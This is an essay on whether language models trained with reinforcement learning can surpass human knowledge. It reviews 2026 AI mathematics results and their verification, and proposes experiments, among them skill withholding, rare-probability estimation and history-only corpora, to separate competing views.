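A second kind of transcendence, skill selection, can overcome shared mistakes if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose lawyers always get a point of law right and everyone else has the same misconception about it. The right answer will be more common than the misconception if lawyers write 80% of the text on the subject, but not if they write 20%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, skill selection requires the one who is more accurate on a topic to also tend to write more about it.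 The model that beat both the lawyer and the chemist on a mixed exam would be an example of skill selection.

Unlike the first two, a third kind, skill generalisation, produces an answer that no author knew. One expert might know which town a person was born in, while another knows which country the town is in. Neither can name the person's country of birth, but a model that has learned from both could. Abreu and colleagues used two-step questions of this type, and argue that a model can answer them if it learns general rules for combining facts instead of memorising each answer.

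In mathematical research, a model could combine a method from one field with a result from another, even if no mathematician knew both. The solution would be new to people and absent from the model's training text, although every part of it came from a human.

### Open problems as a test

Answering a benchmark question usually can't show that a model has gone beyond human knowledge, because the answer is already known. Solving an open problem can, provided nobody has solved it before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in published papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, didn't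 know of a solution.

Bloom later chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting unsolved Erdős problems for a more careful test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The models had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, without internet access but with an offline collection of mathematics papers.

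GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved two problems. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, mostly with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
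| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so Astra would not have found them within the original budget. All 172 attempts at the other problems failed, but Astra averaged fewer than three attempts per problem. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three attempts would all fail 51% of the time. The score of 2 out of 68 is therefore a fair measure of Astra's performance under fixed conditions but a poor estimate of everything it could do.

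By 29 October, other people and models had brought the number of solved problems to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a much larger set of results that OpenAI had published earlier that month.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems or groups of related problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples. Most of the results came from a standard procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time.

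The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrowed as the imaginary part grew. The new proof rules out every zero with a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

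Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who said a human who achieved this result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". But OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so it is weak evidence of what the model can do in three hours. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that people edited the paper to make it easier to read.

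No single mathematician has produced anything like this range of results. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that until very recently nobody could have imagined the frontiers of mathematics moving so far in one day (Infobae, *'Impresionante', 'devastador': OpenAI ha trastocado el mundo de las matemáticas*, 2026). If most of the proofs are right, the model has surpassed every individual author in breadth and speed.

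### What the checks cover

After a proof passes Lean's checks, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Epoch wrote or collected its formal statements before testing the models, and Bloom reviewed the ones Epoch had written. The checker accepted only proofs or disproofs of those exact statements. The five Erdős solutions are therefore among the best-verified results of the year.

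In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements in general matched the original problems. They consider a mismatch unlikely for the zeta result because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the check.

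People have to find any errors in the other proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that those three had no Lean proofs. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

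Even when a Lean proof is correct, the paper published with it may contain a different argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn how the model solved the problem may therefore be studying the wrong proof.

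In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists already use. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the formal statement matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI had not yet shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee said it did "not claim to fully understand". The proof does not solve the other part of the problem, the mass gap.

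OpenAI also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the disproof came with a Lean proof, but that the computer scientists examining it, including two of those who proposed the hypothesis, stressed that their participation did not certify the result.

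### How new are the methods?

Mathematicians who have studied individual AI results mostly describe them as new combinations of existing ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* concludes that the model combined known ideas from several fields and introduced no genuinely new technique. Most people who had worked on the problem believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes Bloom, who credited the model's persistence with approaches that a person might dismiss and its knowledge of many technical tools.

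Another OpenAI result concerned soficity, roughly the question of whether finite systems can approximate every infinite group. The key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes the success to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than a profound leap.

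Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a similar account of a proof that extends his 2016 theorem. The proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped, then overcomes the limits of his approach with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". This is close to what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation, because the necessary knowledge existed but was spread among people who had not combined it.

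The zeta result is harder to classify. The paper reporting it introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers with certain properties, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So a proof can use mostly familiar methods and still reach a conclusion that experts thought was out of reach.

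The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is a better candidate for a new approach. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They could have extended that result to fractions with a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof does not use such a formula. As of 10 October, however, it depended on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

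Tadeusz Balaban developed the techniques behind the Yang–Mills existence proof in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said of the proof that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this account, the model did something that people had not done but probably could have with enough time. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. If a model solved the mass gap problem soon, that would be better evidence of a new method than the existence proof is.

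The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes solving open problems from building theories, and in *Two critical updates re*, Marcus uses this distinction to argue that nothing so far suggests Astra can build theories. Marcus wrote before the October release, which contains far more work to examine. Experts may also take years to judge that work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one specialist found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Readers could miss a new concept in such a paper.

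These assessments support the sceptics' view that models reach new results by recombining existing ideas, but not the conclusion that recombination limits a model to what the people who wrote its training text knew. Combining familiar ideas in new ways, which Boden calls combinational creativity, has been enough to settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Human mathematicians also build most new proofs from existing methods, so the sceptics would need to say what kind of new idea they mean and how to recognise it.

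### Why the proofs can't divide the credit

A correct proof of an open problem goes beyond the training corpus if the corpus contained neither that proof nor an equivalent one. Epoch has good evidence of this for its five problems, because nobody knew a solution before August 2026 and the latest training cut-off it reports for any tested model was June. The question is harder to settle when outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

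But as with GPT-5.2's physics formula, even a proof that is certainly new doesn't show whether pre-training or post-training made it possible. Post-training may only have made the model more likely to keep working until it found the right combination of published ideas, or the base model may have had no realistic chance of finding that combination. Nothing in OpenAI's release rules out either explanation.

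Comparisons between finished models don't settle this either. Astra solved two Erdős problems under the fixed budget, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, but the models may differ in pre-training, post-training or both. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, reported reproducing about half of OpenAI's ten August results within a day using Fable, a model Anthropic had already released. Marcus thinks this suggests that much of OpenAI's achievement may have been finding which problems were ready to be solved. But Fable was also post-trained, so its success doesn't show what a base model could do.

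No one has published how often the matching base model solves any of these problems with the same tools and budget. Outsiders can't measure this because they don't have Astra's base model, and they can't repeat the October experiment either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt should be treated as unverified until OpenAI releases the model.

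For the same reason, the proofs can't settle Sutton's argument. If reinforcement learning gave these models the ability to find new proofs, their success supports his claim that discovery requires learning from experience. If the base models could already find the proofs in practice, learning from text can take a model further than he expects.

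## Experiments that would separate the views

Five experiments could test the three views without relying on companies' undisclosed base models and training data. Each needs a probability threshold agreed beforehand, or supporters of the elicitation view could always say a solution was present at some lower probability. Below, a solution is within a model's reach if the model produces it at least once in a million attempts on average.

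### Withholding a skill

In the most direct experiment, researchers would remove one skill from a fully known corpus, pre-train a model with several billion parameters on it, and then train the model with reinforcement learning on problems that need that skill. They would also train a second model of the same size on the corpus with the skill left in, to measure how well a model of that size can do.

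If the elicitation view is right, the first model should never learn the skill, because there is nothing to elicit. On the creation view, the model could build the skill from others. On the conditional view, it would do so only if it has those other skills and some of its attempts during training succeed. If a model failed to use the skill in several million attempts, then used it regularly after training, that would be strong evidence against the elicitation view. Repeated failure to learn the skill would count against the creation view, provided the model knew the component skills and had easier problems to practise on. Success without the component skills would count against the conditional view.

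Removing a skill from training data is much harder than removing its name. Proof by contradiction, for example, assumes the opposite of a claim and shows that this leads to something impossible. Researchers can easily delete every page that contains the phrase "proof by contradiction", but many such proofs just begin with "suppose not". The same reasoning also occurs outside mathematics, as when a detective argues that a burglar who came through the window would have left mud on the sill. A filter strict enough to catch every case would also remove a lot of ordinary reasoning, and the model might then fail because it had become worse overall.

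In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known scientific discoveries as puzzles without the specialist terms and ask models to solve them. This makes it harder for a model to answer by recognising a term, but it removes nothing from the model's training data.

Testing the model before reinforcement learning can't fully confirm that the removal worked. As Qu points out, a model may have a skill but fail a test that presents it in an unfamiliar form.

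The controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues come fairly close to this design. In them, reinforcement learning failed when pre-training had included almost no school stories. But the researchers withheld a setting rather than a skill, and their small models were trained only on the experiment's own text.

To keep programming out of the training data, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models only on English texts from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. They then tested the models on Python problems, with a few example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on web text, but they solved some problems, and results improved slowly with larger training runs. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that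 moved each letter five places forward, a model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus.

These models learned from examples in the prompt, not from rewards. Applying reinforcement learning to the largest one, with software tests to check its programs, would turn this into a withholding experiment. The easy problems would give training some successes to reward, and the experiment would test whether the model went on to write longer programs that it had never produced.

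### Measuring very small probabilities

To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on a problem is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million consecutive failures on that problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They estimated how often a small model produces a particular output when given random inputs of one kind, such as Spanish text. In two sets of tests, the best method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2 on the paper's own scale, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess.

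The best methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. In the dispute about post-training, the question is fixed and the response is random, but the same idea applies. Suppose a starting model solves a problem once in 100 million attempts, and the trained model solves it half the time. Measuring the first rate to within about 20% by ordinary sampling would take some 2.5 billion responses. With importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from the trained model instead, and gives each correct response y a weight:

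weight = p0(y) / q(y)

Here p0 and q are the response's probabilities under the starting model and the trained model. Wrong responses get a weight of zero. The average weight across all responses estimates the starting model's success probability. If half the responses are correct and the correct ones have an average weight of 1 in 50 million, the estimate is 1 in 100 million. In a good case, a few thousand responses would be enough.

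In a bad case, nearly all the weight comes from one kind of solution that makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the trained model's correct responses. A sample with 1,000 correct responses has a 37% chance of containing no solutions of that kind, and the estimate will then be much too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a related failure when the inputs are random. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them, so the estimate is zero.

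A later approach, often called splitting, multiplies the probabilities of reaching each of a series of checkpoints from the one before. Suppose a solution to the same problem has to pass four checkpoints, the last being the correct answer. One attempt in 100 reaches the first, and one continuation in 100 gets from each checkpoint to the next. The evaluator samples 10,000 openings, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first checkpoint, samples 10,000 continuations of those, and repeats this for the other two. Multiplying the four rates of 1% again gives 1 in 100 million. This takes 40,000 partial responses, and the error is about 20% if all the openings that reach a checkpoint are equally likely to reach the next.

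Splitting also misses any solution that doesn't pass through the checkpoints, and importance sampling misses solutions that the trained model has stopped writing. Both methods are therefore likely to underestimate the starting model's success rate, which would favour the creation view. Researchers could first test them on problems that the starting model solves about once in 100,000 attempts, since ordinary sampling can still measure that rate directly.

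With a reliable method, researchers could estimate the starting probability of every problem that a trained model newly solves. The elicitation view predicts that nearly all were above one in a million. The creation view predicts that some were far lower, perhaps one in a billion. The conditional view predicts such low probabilities only where the model could already do the separate steps and training included easier problems that led up to the hard ones. If all the newly solved problems had started at around one in 10,000, the creation view would lose much of its support.

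### Spending the same compute on sampling

Pass@k comparisons give the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts, but leave out the compute used for training. A stricter test would take 1,000 hard problems with an exact checker and give two methods equal compute. One method would train the starting model on the problems with reinforcement learning, and the other would sample the starting model and check its answers. Researchers would then count the problems each method solves at least once.

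By the estimate used earlier to compare mid-training with reinforcement learning, each token of reinforcement learning takes as much compute as generating five tokens, or four without a reference model. A run with one million rollouts makes 1,000 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems. The same compute would generate 4,000 to 5,000 samples per problem from the starting model.

If training only amplifies solutions the starting model can already reach, sampling from that model should do about as well as training or better, because it makes more attempts. Training should solve more problems if it builds new abilities, because each round starts from a better model. In the earlier ten-step example, 5,000 samples from the starting model would almost certainly all fail, while a model that had learned to do each step reliably would soon succeed.

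A single comparison at this size wouldn't settle the matter, because 5,000 samples would probably contain no correct solution to a problem that the starting model solves once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers would have to repeat the test with 10 and 100 times the compute. The elicitation view predicts that sampling eventually catches up, while the creation view predicts that reinforcement learning keeps its lead. On the conditional view, the lead should depend on whether the 1,000 problems include some that the starting model can already solve occasionally. A lead on a set containing only problems far out of its reach would count against the conditional view.

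The main confounder is luck. Sampling the starting model many times gives it more chances to reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the best problems to use are formal proofs, where every step can be checked. The experiment should also use the starting model's best settings, including a well-chosen opening.

Existing results allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 rollouts and no reference model, so it took about as much compute as generating 1.8 million samples. That would have given the base model another 2,200 attempts at each of the 821 test problems. The base model was already ahead with 256 attempts, so counting the training compute would have increased its lead. Training can still be worthwhile, because the trained model can go on to answer millions of other questions. Spread over a million questions, the same compute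 would allow fewer than two extra attempts at each.

### Stopping the training data at a date

A corpus can also lack an idea because nobody had thought of it yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on all human information up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version, in which an AI system has to rediscover known breakthroughs independently.

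The exact training cutoff matters. Einstein published one of general relativity's central ideas, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same, in 1907, and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on texts up to 1911 would therefore start with that idea, while one trained on texts up to 1906 would not.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) expects language models to fail this kind of test. He argues that they can find patterns and derive consequences but can't invent a new kind of explanation. In Einstein's day, Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly, so learning to reduce prediction errors would not have led a system to replace it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's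 assumptions. If so, the 1911 version might be too easy.

Zahavy's argument about data also does not account for a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. A model could detect this conflict in the texts without new measurements.

Several teams built language models trained only on historical text in 2025 and 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others. They asked each model to explain and date historical events and to answer multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

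| Model | Latest training texts | Parameters | Events before that date recalled correctly | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30.3% |

Guessing would get about 25% of the science questions right, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, gets 77.4%. If a model struggles with easy school science, its failure to discover general relativity is very weak evidence of what language models can or can't do in principle.

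Small and poorly transcribed corpora explain part of this weakness. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens and talkie on 260 billion. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, reports that the Ranke-4B family, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, was trained on 80 billion. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70%.

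The tests' modern wording also accounts for part of TypewriterLM's low score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Larger models may also help. Levine and colleagues estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

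If a history-only model succeeded, the first suspicion would be that later information had leaked into its training data. Talkie contains information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after 1930. TypewriterLM had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because the library's records dated some journals by the year they began, so later volumes passed the filter. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900.

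Later texts can leak a discovery without mentioning it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can learn the outcome of an event from later texts even if the exact question never appears in them. Similarly, an editor introducing an old physics book in the 1920s might mention that physicists no longer believed in the ether. The tokenizer can also leak information, because one built from later texts gives more compact tokens to words that only became common later, as *SciTBERT* (2026) notes. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their tokenizer from the historical corpus.

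Post-training also risks introducing modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's responses, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues instead built their example responses from words in historical passages.

Testing for leaks is difficult because the models recall so little. TypewriterLM recalled at most 0.6% of the events after its cut-off, even by a lenient standard. But by the strict standard it recalled only 6.2% of the events before the cut-off, even though many of them were probably in its training texts. Its failure to recall a later event is therefore weak evidence that the event was absent from those texts.

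Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a modern model on a recent discovery that it should not know about. This avoids the small corpus available for historical tests. The open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 come close to such a test. Historical tests could also start with easier discoveries. Levine and colleagues mention patents for the helicopter and for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. If a model reached several minor inventions but no major theory, the failure on relativity would be much more informative.

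Researchers would have to sample a date-limited model heavily before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether post-training was responsible for its discovery. The elicitation view predicts that, given enough samples, the model before reinforcement learning would also reach any discovery the trained one makes. The creation view predicts that some discoveries appear only after training. Under the conditional view, this happens only if the corpus contains the ideas the discovery needs and the model can already solve some easier problems of the same kind.

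Work on this experiment has already begun. One version of GPT-1900 starts from a base model trained only on texts from before 1900. It is then trained further on physics texts from the same period, fine-tuned, and finally trained with what its developer calls "discovery RL". A similar model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, which cover Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

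The reward would have to be hard to earn by luck. Explaining the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit would not be enough, because in 1898 Paul Gerber published a formula that gives the right figure but is based on a different theory. The bending of starlight is a better check, since general relativity predicts twice the angle that Einstein calculated in 1911.

### Following the same unsolved problems through a long run

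Before training, researchers could collect problems that the starting model almost never solves, estimate its chance of solving each, and sort them into three groups with chances of around 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. They would keep these problems out of training and measure the model's success on them after every stage. Training would use other problems, and Zhang and colleagues suggest regularly checking which of those the model fails with one attempt but solves with several, so that harder ones enter training as the model improves.

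The elicitation view predicts that the model will learn to solve the first group and then stop improving, however long training continues. The creation view predicts that it will go on to solve the second group and later the third. On the conditional view, progress should continue as long as there are suitable training problems and the model has the necessary skills. If progress stops because a skill is missing, teaching that skill in mid-training should restart it. Regular success on the third group would be very hard to reconcile with the elicitation view. The creation view would be similarly hard to defend if several well-supplied runs all stopped improving after the first group.

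Repeated testing can look like progress even if the model learns nothing. Suppose a model solves each problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, and researchers draw 256 samples per problem at each of ten stages. The model will have solved about 12% of the problems at least once after the first stage and about 72% after the tenth. Researchers should therefore count the problems solved at each stage separately and give the unchanged starting model the same number of new attempts.

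A model can also stop improving before it reaches a real limit, either because no problems of the right difficulty remain or because its responses have become too similar to one another. Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with new problems would help distinguish these causes from a real limit.

Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Yue and colleagues tested one model at several stages of training, but they kept training it on the same small set of problems. Cai and colleagues re-sorted their problems in each round, but a teacher supplied solutions to some of the hardest.

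| Test | Elicitation view | Creation view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after removing a skill | The skill never appears | The model can build it from other skills | It appears only if the model has the component skills and samples some successes |
| Starting probability of newly solved problems | Nearly all above one in a million | Some far below | Far below only where the steps were reliable and easier problems led up to them |
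| Equal compute for training and sampling | Sampling catches up as the budget grows | Training keeps its lead | Training leads only if some problems are already within reach |
| Discovery made after the cut-off date | The untrained model also reaches it, given enough samples | Some discoveries appear only after training | They appear only if the corpus contains the ideas they need |
| Long training in stages | Gains stop at problems the starting model could reach | Harder groups follow in turn | Gains last as long as suitable problems and skills do |
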